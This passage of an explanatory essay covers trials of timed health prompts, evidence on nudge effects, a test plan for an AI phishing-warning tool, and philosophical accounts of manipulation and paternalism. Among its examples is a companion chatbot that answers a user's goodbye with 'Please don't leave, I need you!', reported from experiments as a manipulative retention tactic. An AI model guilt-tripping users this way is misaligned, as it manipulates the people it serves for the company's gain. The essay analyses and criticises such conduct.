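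The "past" term matters because the effect depends on the schedule. As Qian and colleagues point out, a prompt may have a large effect on someone who gets one every other day and no effect on someone who gets four a day and has stopped looking. A company therefore can't infer the effect of ten prompts a day from a trial that used three.

Over the six weeks, a suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253, an increase of 14% that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps (p = 0.02), while the researchers detected no effect from suggestions to break up sitting. At the start, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, but by day 29 the researchers could no longer detect its effect, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018).

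A one-week test of HeartSteps would have made its prompts look very effective. The later decline in their effect is also more trustworthy than a fall in daily steps would be, because prompts were assigned at random on every day of the trial. Bad weather in week five, for example, would reduce walking both with and without a prompt. The trial can't show why the prompts became less effective, though habituation, the tendency to respond less to a repeated signal, is a natural explanation.

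Three suggestions a day at 35 extra steps each add about 105 steps, or roughly a minute of walking. That total assumes people don't compensate by walking less later, which a half-hour step count wouldn't reveal. Everyone in the trial also wore an activity tracker and could see a graph of their steps, so the trial can't show what the whole app achieved compared with no app.

The method suits prompts meant to change what a person does now. It is a poor fit for a phishing lesson that should still work next month, because a lesson given on Monday still affects the person on Tuesday, even if she is randomly assigned no lesson that day. To compare whole strategies, researchers need to randomise people once at the start. A trial of BariFit, a programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery, used both kinds of randomisation. Each morning it randomised whether a person got a reminder to record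 food, but it assigned each person at the start to one of two ways of setting step goals.

### When an algorithm chooses the moment

Later versions of HeartSteps used AI to decide when to send a prompt. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists three trials of these versions. Two trials in Seattle each followed about 60 heart patients, one for six months and the other for nine. The third followed 79 overweight adults in Southern California for a year.

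The algorithm predicts from the person's situation, such as her location and recent activity, how many steps a prompt would add. It then estimates the chance that a prompt will help and sends one with that probability, so if the chance is 70%, it sends a prompt seven times in ten. It updates its predictions from what the person does. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 91 users that kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8. Even when the estimate was close to 0% or 100%, the system still sent prompts at some moments and not at others, so researchers could compare the two.

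An algorithm like this will seem to find personal patterns where none exist, because a few lucky results early on make it send more prompts in the same situations. Ghosh and colleagues checked for this among 63 users with enough data. For 18 of them, the algorithm had favoured the same choice, prompting or not prompting, at least 90% of the time. The researchers then reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of these users, in which prompts made no difference. About a fifth of the simulated trials had more than 18 such users, so the original result could easily be due to chance.

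Looking at the two choices separately gave a clearer answer. The algorithm consistently favoured prompting for 17 users, more than in any simulation, and consistently favoured not prompting for only one, fewer than in any simulation. It had probably learned that prompts help many people, but there was no sign that it had identified people who were better off without them. It also seemed to have learned that prompts worked better at times of day when a user's activity had been steadier than usual. The patterns for engagement with the app looked like noise, although the designers had expected engagement to matter too.

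This kind of check would also be useful for security products whose vendors say that AI finds the best time to deliver training. But the check doesn't show that better timing makes people walk more. To test that, researchers would have to assign some people to the algorithm and others to prompts at random times. The year-long trial described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* had a single group, so it doesn't allow that comparison.

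Timing rules that work for one group may also fail for another. The Seattle participants walked most around midday, while those in Southern California, who took part after the pandemic began, walked most in the morning and late afternoon. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that an algorithm can't experiment freely on people, because badly timed prompts may lead them to delete the app. Xu and colleagues propose testing algorithms on simulated users first. Simulations could eliminate bad designs cheaply, but a company would still need a trial with real people.

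### How large an effect to expect

A company planning a trial has to guess the size of the effect, because detecting a small effect takes many participants. Published research on nudges overstates their effects. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 estimates and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who weren't nudged.

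Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same estimates in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so failed nudges tend to go unpublished. The researchers combined models that estimate how often unwelcome results go unpublished with models that test whether small studies report suspiciously large effects. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. It was 0.00 for nudges that provide information and 0.01 for those that assist a decision, a category that includes reminders. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

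These averages combine very different studies. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to pooling them, and Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation between them is important. One of the largest effects in the collection comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more when they were served bigger portions.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes even the near-zero average. The correction models assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished harmful nudges. The data are equally consistent with most nudges having tiny benefits and a few having large ones. By the article's calculation, the nudges that help have an average effect of 0.26 even in the model Maier and colleagues used.

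But that figure is a poor guide for planning. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, and a company doesn't know beforehand which half its prompt belongs to. The article's better point is that an average near zero doesn't prove every nudge fails, which is a reason for a company to test its particular prompt.

The newest evidence is no more encouraging. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from field studies that tried to make people's behaviour greener without paying them. The corrected average was zero. Without the models that penalise small studies, however, the evidence favoured neither zero nor a real effect, so the answer depends partly on the method of correction.

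Trials without missing results, such as the government trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected, are a better guide. Those trials had an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, close to the 1.7 points for the San Diego lessons. Most of the forecasters whom DellaVigna and Linos asked to predict the government results guessed too high, but people who worked on nudges for a living were almost exactly right. A company should therefore plan its trial to detect an effect of one or two points, even if it hopes for more.

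### A test plan for an AI prompt

Suppose a company with 15,000 employees is considering an AI system that reads incoming email and tracks what people do with it. When the system predicts that someone is about to fall for a scam, it shows them a warning they can dismiss. The company already sends test emails, and about 10% of staff click on each one.

The company should randomise whole teams, because colleagues talk about warnings and share habits. It could divide 300 teams of 50 people into three equal groups. The first group doesn't get the software. In the second, the software records warnings without showing them. The third group sees the warnings. The company should tell both monitored groups about the monitoring, since people can't react to monitoring they don't know about. Comparing the second and third groups gives the effect of the warnings, and comparing the first and third gives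 the effect of introducing the whole system.

If the company randomised individuals, it would need about 3,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in clicks from 10% to 8%. Randomising teams would require more people, because teammates resemble one another. With a modest correlation of 0.01 within teams, the company would need about 4,800 per group, so groups of 5,000 are just large enough.

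The main result should count everyone in each group, including people who never trigger a warning. With the silent group, researchers can also see what happened to people who did trigger one. The figures below are invented and cover one test email.

| | Silent group | Warning group |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked among the 600 people the software flagged | 240 (40%) | 150 (25%) |
| Clicked among the other 4,400 | 260 (5.9%) | 260 (5.9%) |
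| Clicked among all 5,000 | 500 (10.0%) | 410 (8.2%) |

The warning lowers clicks by 15 percentage points among the people it targets and by 1.8 points across the workforce. The company needs the second figure to judge how much safer it is, though a vendor might advertise the first. An analyst who compares the 25% with the 5.9% in the same column might wrongly conclude that warnings cause clicks. The comparison across the first row is most reliable for the earliest warnings, because people who have seen several may behave differently and trigger fewer warnings.

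The company must not tell the software which emails are tests, or the warnings will be unrealistically accurate, as they were in the 2021 Swiss experiment. It should also vary the lures and send them to each team in a different order, so that a month of easy lures isn't mistaken for progress.

The company should count false alarms separately. In the warning group, it can record how many warnings appear on genuine emails and how often people then delay or ignore something they should have answered. The silent group shows how often people do so without a warning. To find a good threshold, the company could give half of the warning teams a stricter setting than the other half. It could also withhold the warning from a random fifth of flagged test emails, which would create a micro-randomised trial within the larger one. If the difference in how people respond to emails with and without a warning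 shrinks from month to month, alert fatigue is a likely cause. This part should use only test emails, because withholding warnings from suspected real attacks would be reckless.

Clicks on test emails are a process measure. The final outcome, harm from real attacks such as stolen accounts and money, is much harder to study. If 5 employees in 1,000 lose control of an account each year and the warnings prevent a fifth of these losses, confirming that would take about 70,000 people per group. One company can't do that alone, but it can record the losses and publish them with their margin of error so that others can pool the results. Otherwise, as with AI Consult, it may find better process scores but an unclear effect on the people the system was meant to help.

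After six months, the company should switch the warnings off for a random half of the warning teams and continue the test emails for another two months. If those teams still click less than the silent group, they have probably learned something. If they click more, they may have come to rely on the software, and an outage would be dangerous. The call-centre study could investigate this only through accidental outages.

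The company can also use the group without the software to measure how monitoring burdens its staff. Stress, for example, is easier to study than stolen accounts. If monitoring raises stress by as much as the smaller of the two estimates in the research on workplace surveillance, about 320 survey answers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The warnings also take up staff time. Twelve warnings a month at ten seconds each take two minutes per person, or about 170 hours across 5,000 people.

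Before the trial starts, the company should publish the main outcome it will measure and the smallest effect that would justify buying the system. The contract should require the vendor to record the date of any change to the AI model or its thresholds during the trial. Otherwise it will be hard to tell which change produced the result, as it was at Penda.

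## When a nudge becomes manipulation

A trial can show that a prompt changes what people do, but not whether it does so in an acceptable way. Philosophers disagree about where acceptable influence ends and manipulation begins, and their definitions give conflicting verdicts on prompts that employers and app companies already use. Four examples bring out the differences:

- A clinician at Penda Health gets a red alert that names a problem in a patient's record and gives the reason for concern.
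- An employee who has failed a phishing test gets an email, copied to her manager, warning that another failure will mean compulsory training.
- A simulated phishing email promises staff a bonus.
- A companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!"

In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed its staff about a $650 holiday bonus that didn't exist and asked them to fill in some details to get it, according to the Copper Courier, an Arizona news site. About 500 people fell for it. Two days later they learned that they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake their security training.

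### Getting round a person's reason

Manipulation seems to differ from persuasion in that it doesn't engage the other person's judgement. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) discusses the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson's definition of manipulation as influence that "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it were as effective as people think.

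Taken literally, though, "bypassing" covers hardly any real manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who nags or sulks still leaves the other person able to think the decision over, and so does the chatbot. If the definition instead covers every influence other than rational argument, then showing people frightening pictures of the effects of texting while driving counts as manipulation, and so does wearing a suit to a job interview.

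Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by arguing that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it, so that her own thinking leads her to respond badly to the reasons she has. This describes the GoDaddy email well, since an employee who trusts her company and wants $650 is reasoning sensibly from a false premise. But philosophers define "reason" in several ways, and the verdict can depend on the definition. Renzo also counts as manipulation some cases in which people do the right thing for the wrong reason. An employee who checks links to avoid embarrassment in front of her manager may be such a case, or she may have gained one more good reason to check.

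### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that online manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, and that they don't notice and couldn't easily notice. People feel used when they find out because they thought they had made up their own minds. The bonus email fits this definition until the company reveals the test. The red alert and the warning email don't fit it because their purpose isn't hidden.

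Klenk objects that some manipulation is visible. House hunters may know why the kitchen smells of fresh cookies, and customers may know why cancelling a subscription takes so many steps. The chatbot's plea is also visible. In the experiments on companion apps, most people who kept chatting after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, so they had presumably noticed the attempt to keep them.

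Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration. If she gives in, she has acted on a bad reason, and if she couldn't resist, she was coerced. This reply is consistent, but it excludes guilt trips, which many people would list among their first examples of manipulation.

A more promising reply is that something about a visible message can still be hidden. Klenk asks whether the hidden part has to be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the message came about. The chatbot's user can easily work out the outcome and the mechanism, but she can't tell whether the company tested that sentence on thousands of people and kept it because it sold subscriptions.

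Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if exposing an influence is enough to stop it being manipulation, companies can tell users to be more alert instead of changing their own behavior.

### Induced mistakes

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. The bonus email induces a false belief, and the chatbot's plea induces guilt that doesn't suit the situation, unless the chatbot really would suffer.

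Philosophers disagree about who decides what counts as falling short of the ideal. Penda's red alerts about tests didn't mark worse records, so they gave clinicians no good reason for extra alarm. Noggle's 1996 account judges influence by the influencer's own beliefs. Penda's engineers presumably believed the colours were right, so on that account they made an error but didn't manipulate anyone. Sunstein prefers an objective standard, by which the alarm does fall short. Anyone who adopts that standard needs a further condition, such as an intention to mislead, to explain why a faulty alert designed in good faith isn't manipulation.

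Noggle's original idea has trouble accounting for pressure. The warning copied to the manager may be entirely true and still make the employee uncomfortable enough to comply. Some philosophers count such pressure as manipulation if it falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused.

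In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the person acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. On this account, trickery and manipulative pressure are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake. A user who knows she should go to bed but gives in to a chatbot's pleading has made one. An employee who checks links after a warning email, to avoid a tedious course, probably hasn't made a mistake, so the email would be pressure without manipulation.

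Manipulative pressure probably doesn't always work this way. Someone whose colleagues push him into joining a prank may correctly judge that refusing would do him more harm than good. He has then followed his better judgement, but it still seems natural to say that they manipulated him.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk judges whether influence is manipulative by why the influencer chose a particular means. Manipulation, on this view, is influence that aims to be effective but whose form isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk (2021) called this carelessness in *(Online) manipulation*, but later changed the term to indifference because manipulators often plan with great care. A manipulator may still tell the truth, but only if doing so is effective.

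Klenk suggests a test that compares the message sent with the one the sender would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. A chatbot designed to reveal reasons might remind a user of a question she had wanted to ask, or just say goodbye, but it would not say "I need you!" Penda's alert does well on this test because it includes the reason for concern. The warning email is harder to judge. The employee learns nothing about phishing from seeing her manager copied in, and the company may have done it only because it gets results. But the email does inform her of a real consequence.

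Klenk's account of manipulation may be too broad. He admits that generative AI might be manipulative by nature, since a language model produces likely text whether or not that text gives anyone a good reason. The label would then not distinguish a good health assistant from a bad one. Klenk leaves this problem open. One possible answer is to judge a product by the function of its messages, as he suggests for software without intentions, so that an assistant built to give users reasons would not count as manipulative. But, as he acknowledges, the account still lacks a reliable way to tell when indifference explains the choice of a message.

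### Sunstein's eight definitions

Sunstein doubts that any single definition of manipulation covers every case and offers eight related ones. They share the idea that manipulation fails to respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The first covers only trickery. The eighth covers any influence meant to affect thought or action that fails to respect this capacity but involves no lies or deception. He thinks the eighth may be the best available for law and policy.

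The eighth definition can include guilt. Sunstein's example is someone who says, "I will be just devastated if you do not go to my birthday party". But he doesn't think every emotional appeal is manipulative. If a girl cries because her mother won't come to the school play, her mother learns something she ought to consider. If the girl is faking, she is both deceiving and manipulating her mother. So when the chatbot says "I need you!", it respects the user's judgement only if it is sincere, and there is little reason to think it is.

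Sunstein concedes that the eighth definition is a bit too broad, since talking down to someone also shows a lack of respect for her judgement. Oddly, the bonus email no longer counts as manipulation under this definition because it is so plainly deceptive. This matters little in practice, because Sunstein thinks deception is generally wrong too. He also says that an employer who threatens to fire people unless they work on Saturdays is coercing them. The warning email, which threatens compulsory training, looks like a much milder case of the same thing.

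### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each account to the four prompts. The pressure account is the view that pressure short of coercion is enough for manipulation.

| Account | Red alert with a reason | Warning copied to manager | Fake bonus email | Guilt after a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subverting reason | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Only if something important is hidden |
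| Induced mistake | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if someone intended it |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indifference | No | Depends on why the manager gets a copy | Yes | Yes |
| Sunstein's eighth definition | No | No, closer to coercion | No, because it is deception | Yes |

The red alert is not manipulative under any of the six accounts, but only if its stated reason is the real one. The accounts differ most on the warning email, which is a problem because employers routinely send such emails. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature that makes people complain of manipulation, and ask whether it is objectionable, than to agree on a definition. In the warning email, that feature is pressure from someone with power over the employee's career. An employer can then ask whether the pressure is fair and in proportion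 to the risk, whether or not it counts as manipulation.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. It insults people's dignity and autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their lives. The second reason is weaker when the software has information that the person lacks, such as the real address behind a link, and much stronger when the person is deciding whether to stop chatting and go to bed.

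### Deceiving one's own staff

GoDaddy apologised for its test and conceded that it had been insensitive, but said it resembled real attacks. Employers have a serious argument for realistic tests, since criminals do promise bonuses, and staff at UC San Diego Health clicked on nearly a third of the fake emails about vacation policy. A company that left out every tempting subject would get a low failure rate but learn little about its real risk.

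But some lures do more harm than others. A fake parcel notice wastes a minute of an employee's time, while a false promise of $650 disappoints someone who has already planned how to spend it. She may also be less likely to trust the next genuine message about her pay. In *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*, Melanie Volkamer, Angela Sasse and Franziska Boehm (2020) warn that such tests can damage employees' trust in the organisation and their confidence in their own abilities. They conclude that many organisations would get better protection at lower cost from technical security, a good system for reporting incidents and other ways of raising awareness.

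Many philosophers think manipulation is always wrong to some degree but a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. By that standard, the bonus email is hard to defend as training. The lessons in San Diego lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and an employer can remind staff about phishing without deceiving them. The email is easier to defend as a measurement, because an employer can't learn how staff respond to a realistic lure if it announces the test. That would justify an occasional test with no penalty for failing, perhaps with a less cruel lure, but not GoDaddy's compulsory retraining.

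Consent could also affect whether manipulation is wrong. Poker players accept that others will bluff, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives trickery in games as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong. Staff who had agreed to phishing tests, and had a say in which subjects were off limits, would be in a similar position. Most employees have at most read a line about testing in a security policy, which is much weaker than agreement.

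### When software learns what works on whom

A fixed warning gives everyone the same reason for caution. Suppose instead that a security product can show either of two true warnings above a suspicious email. One says that the sender's web address is a day old, and the other says that the head of security will see who clicks. The first stops Anna from clicking 60% of the time and the second 80%, and for Ben the figures are reversed. If half the staff are like Anna and half like Ben, showing everyone the same warning stops 70% of clicks. Software that learns which warning works better on each person can stop 80%.

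Ben now gets a fact about the email, and Anna gets a reminder that her boss is watching. On Noggle's account, the software may be steering Anna's attention away from the most important question, whether the email is genuine. On Klenk's account, both have a complaint because the software chose each message for its effect, and Ben got a good reason only by luck. Some people will find this verdict too harsh in Ben's case, but he is still at risk, because the software would switch him to a worse reason as soon as one worked better.

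Tailored nudges are also harder to discuss. Colleagues who all see the same warning can complain about it together. But Anna doesn't know that Ben's warning is different, or that the software chose hers because of how she reacted last month.

It is unclear how far software can exploit such differences. Koralus points out that reliable framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose, are hard to find. Some also weaken with experience. For example, people tend to value a thing more once they own it, but experienced traders do so less. A human designer therefore has few dependable effects to use. Software that tries thousands of wordings could find more, and replace each one when it stops working. But it could also treat chance variation as a personal pattern, as the reanalysis of the HeartSteps walking app showed. The tailored message would then be less effective,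 though Klenk could still call it manipulative because of how the software selected it.

### Manipulation without an intention

Perhaps nobody at the security company wanted to frighten Anna. Klenk describes web tools that test several designs on visitors and automatically adopt the most successful one. A shop owner who uses such a tool may want only more sales but end up with a page that tricks customers. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses Noggle's account as the leading example of a view on which a manipulator must intentionally influence the other person's attitudes. If that intention has to include a wish to mislead, neither the shop owner nor the software counts as a manipulator.

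Even among people, manipulation may not require a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and although Joan doesn't consciously intend this, her behaviour seems manipulative. Marcia Baron argues that trying to get someone to do what you want, while being reckless about how you do it, is enough for manipulation.

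The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions on whether algorithms can manipulate people. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that software never manipulates. One could also say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

Looking at the designers' care is practical because it directs the complaint to people who can do something about it. It also allows their responsibility to grow over time. When a companion app first replies to a goodbye with a guilt trip, its makers may truthfully say that the model picked this up from fiction. That answer is no longer good enough once they have seen that such replies keep users online and have left the replies in place. A learning system also can't be judged once and for all at launch,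 because its messages may change every week.

A filter for manipulative phrases would also catch innocent ones. As Klenk notes, "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of a fair complaint. To tell whether a nudge is manipulative, an outsider needs to know what the software optimises and which alternatives it rejected.

### Whether a nudge survives disclosure

Disclosure is an obvious remedy for hidden influence, but Luc Bovens (2009), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, suspected that it would often spoil the effect, because nudges that exploit quirks of decision-making work best when people are unaware of them. Students who learn that the cafeteria has rearranged its food to improve their diet may deliberately skip the salad.

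Most experiments have not found that telling people about a nudge weakens its effect. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care, with one option already selected. The researchers told some people about this default beforehand and others afterwards, when they could still change their answers. The default influenced both groups. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, tested a default contribution to climate protection. The default raised contributions, and telling people about its possible influence, its purpose or both made no detectable difference.

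A field study by Floor Kroese and colleagues (2016), *Nudging Healthy Food Choices*, also supports this. It compared three snack shops at Dutch railway stations. Two moved healthier food to the checkout, and one of them also put up a sign explaining why. Both sold more of the healthier food. With only one shop per condition, the study is weak evidence by itself.

These results weaken Bovens's suspicion, but people may have skimmed the disclosures, and finding no difference doesn't prove there is none. All three studies also disclosed an arrangement that was the same for everyone. None told a person what she had done to trigger a message, or that software had chosen the wording because it worked on her. The chatbot's plea might well be less persuasive if it came with a note that such lines increase subscription income.

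Bovens also considered a general announcement that an institution uses nudges too little, and pointing out each one too much. He asked that a watchful person be able to spot each nudge as it happens. A staff handbook that mentions email monitoring provides only the general announcement. The warning above a suspicious email is easy to spot, but even a watchful employee who has read the handbook can't tell whether it appeared because of the email, her risk score or a mistake she made in March. A short line such as "You are seeing this because the sender's address is new" would disclose the trigger, provided it was true.

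A phishing test can't meet this standard, because it works only if employees don't recognise it as a test. An employer can announce the programme beforehand and explain each email afterwards, but it still has to deceive employees when they receive the email.

In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), Neil Levy argues that many nudges need less defence than critics suppose, because these nudges give people reasons. Staff enrolled in a pension plan by default may reasonably take this as a recommendation from someone who has looked into the matter. Following it is no more irrational than taking a knowledgeable friend's advice. Klenk makes the related point that people often accept testimony without conscious reasoning, yet testimony is not usually manipulation.

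On Levy's view, the colour of Penda's alert is a kind of reason, because red amounts to advice that this problem deserves attention now. How good a reason it is depends on how reliable the advice is. For diagnosis and treatment, red did mark the worse records, so a busy clinician had some reason to trust it even before reading the explanation. If the developers started choosing colours to raise compliance instead of to indicate danger, clinicians would keep reacting to red as a warning about the patient, even though it was now meant to change their own behaviour.

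## When a nudge becomes paternalism

Whether a nudge is paternalistic depends on whose good it is supposed to serve, while whether it is manipulative depends on how it works. A chatbot's break reminder can be completely honest and still be paternalistic, because the company has decided that the user would be better off doing something else. The message "Please don't leave, I need you!" is manipulative on most accounts, but it isn't paternalistic if its purpose is to keep a customer paying.

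### Means, ends and mistakes

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A GPS device is paternalistic about means, because the driver picks the destination and the device picks the route. A text message that reminds a forgetful heart patient to take pills he wants to take is also paternalistic about means. A device would be paternalistic about ends if it sent a driver to a salad bar when she had asked for a burger restaurant.

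People use "soft" and "hard" paternalism in two ways. For many philosophers, soft paternalism stops people only from doing what they haven't knowingly chosen. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism would stop him even if he knew the danger and wanted to cross. Writers on nudges often use "soft" to mean mild, and "hard" for bans and penalties. Holding the man back is therefore soft in the first sense but hard in the second.

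A phishing warning is usually soft in both senses. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) gives the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Her choice is a mistake by her own standards, and so is typing a password into a fake payroll site. Hausman contrasts her with Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. Mary had no false beliefs, so it is harder to say which of her preferences was mistaken. Someone who chats with an AI companion until two in the morning is more like Mary than Gertrude.

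### The case for libertarian paternalism

Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism* that paternalism is often unavoidable. A cafeteria director, for example, can arrange the food to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. Few people would recommend the second or third option.

Their second argument is that steering need not involve coercion. When one company began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically, initial participation rose from 49% to 86%, and anyone could still opt out. They argue that requiring everyone to choose wouldn't be neutral either, because many people would rather not have to. In their 2008 book, they add that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

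For planners who don't know which arrangement is best, Thaler and Sunstein suggest picking the one that the fewest people opt out of. This rule favours automatic enrolment in pension plans, because hardly anyone leaves after being enrolled, while many join if the default is to stay out. It is only a rough guide, since people may stay in a plan out of inertia.

### Is the interruption unavoidable?

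The cafeteria argument doesn't justify monitoring, because an employer can choose not to monitor. But defenders of prompts can reply that once software has detected a danger, withholding the warning is also a decision. If a hospital's records system has already calculated that a dose is ten times too high, a manager who switches off the alert is responsible for that choice.

This is a good reply when the system has the information for some other reason. But an employer can't decide to scan private messages and then argue that it had to respond because it had read them. Koralus makes a similar point about governments, which must leave alone many things they could stop. Treating every failure to intervene as a kind of intervention would remove that limit.

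### Can an employee opt out?

An employee might want to dismiss one prompt, turn off all prompts or stop the monitoring. Many workplace systems only let employees dismiss individual prompts, and some record the dismissals. Bowdoin's security staff review overrides, and Penda's managers told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved.

Suppose a warning appears above an invoice that an accounts clerk is 95% sure is genuine. If she obeys the warning and the invoice is genuine, the supplier waits another day for payment and nobody blames her. If she ignores it and the invoice is fake, the log shows that she was warned. She therefore has a reason to obey even when she thinks the warning is probably wrong. Dismissing it still takes one click, but the risk of blame means it no longer meets Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, which requires that people can avoid it easily and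 with little burden.

Logging overrides also makes the opt-out test unreliable, because a low override rate could mean that staff agree with the warnings or that they are afraid of having overrides recorded. An employer could check by making overrides anonymous for a random half of the staff. If that half overrides far more often, fear probably explains much of the compliance in the other half.

### Freedom and control over one's own thinking

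Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) accept that nudges leave people's options almost unchanged, but argue that nudges can still reduce autonomy, which they define as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes their argument at length. An employer who offers a new pension plan gives staff another option, whereas one who sets a default because staff won't get round to changing it pushes them towards an option without persuading them.

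Hausman and Welch suggest that a nudge can be worse than a penalty. They imagine a government that successfully uses subliminal television messages to get people to brush their teeth. This may threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts, because the drivers know what they are choosing and why. By the same reasoning, openly blocking an employee from sending customers' bank details, and honestly explaining why, may be more respectful than having software try different wordings until she complies.

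They accept that shaping choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, and that some interventions counteract hasty decisions without favouring any option. A cooling-off period, for example, gives people time to change their minds. A ten-second pause before a link opens would be similar. A warning that the sender's web address is a day old would count as rational persuasion if people respond to it because of that fact. The objection applies more to prompts that rely on embarrassment, false urgency or habit.

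Hausman and Welch accept that pure rational persuasion is rare, since even a good argument can succeed because of the speaker's smile, but they think the aim still matters. Someone who tries to persuade with facts leaves the judgement to the other person, while someone who exploits inattention tries to replace that person's judgement.

### Who knows what people really want?

Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves", a condition meant to stop planners from imposing their own values. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that they use the phrase in two senses. Sometimes it refers to what people would choose if they had complete information, attention and self-control. Nobody can observe these choices, so planners can easily substitute their own opinions. At other times it refers to people who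 admit that they are acting against their own judgement, like the dinner guests who thanked Thaler for taking away a bowl of cashews. Sugden agrees that the guests wanted the nudge, but thinks such cases are much less common.

Sugden imagines asking Jane, an overweight customer at the cafeteria, why she picks cream cake over fruit. She might say that she can't resist it. But she might also say that she enjoys it more than the prospect of living to a great age, that she will eat better in a few years, or that her fat grandparents lived long lives. She admits to a failure of self-control only in the first answer, and Sugden guesses that the others would be more common.

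Sunstein responded by asking about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70% said yes. This is weak evidence against Sugden, because Sunstein began the question by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, and someone who admits to one may still think eating cake today was a good choice. Sunstein also says that the phrase was meant only to limit what paternalists may do, not to show that nudges aren't paternalistic. He concedes that it sometimes fails to settle the matter. For example, a woman enrolled by default in a cheap health plan may be happy with it, but she would have been just as happy with an expensive one.

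In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman (2021) argue that planners need, and lack, knowledge not only of people's preferences but also of how large each person's bias is and what that person already does about it. For example, if someone's diet allows dessert at weekends, a diet app that warns her about dessert every Saturday would be correcting a mistake she hasn't made.

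Biases also differ between people, and one person's biases can offset each other. In one study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29% of people gave too much weight to having money now, and 37% gave too much weight to having it later. A prompt to save more would push the second group the wrong way. Someone who dislikes immediate effort but is overconfident about the rewards may work about the right amount, and correcting only the overconfidence would lead them to work too little.

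In a Cato Institute piece, Sunstein proposes looking at what people choose when they are well informed and reasonably free from bias. Rizzo and Whitman think this kind of answer assumes away the problem of how a planner could find out what a particular person would choose under those conditions.

Hausman's simpler solution is to stop looking for people's true preferences. A cafeteria manager needs only rules of thumb, such as that fruit is healthier than mousse and that better health is good for most people. These rules are too crude to justify a ban, but they can justify a nudge, because people the rules don't fit can ignore the nudge. The argument depends on nudges being easy to refuse, so it doesn't justify a prompt that employees are afraid to dismiss.

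The knowledge problem matters more for some nudges than for others. Hardly anyone wants to give a criminal their password, so the main uncertainty about a phishing warning is whether the email is fake. When a nudge concerns food, sleep or time online, it is often unclear whether the person is making a mistake.

### Whose interest does the prompt serve?

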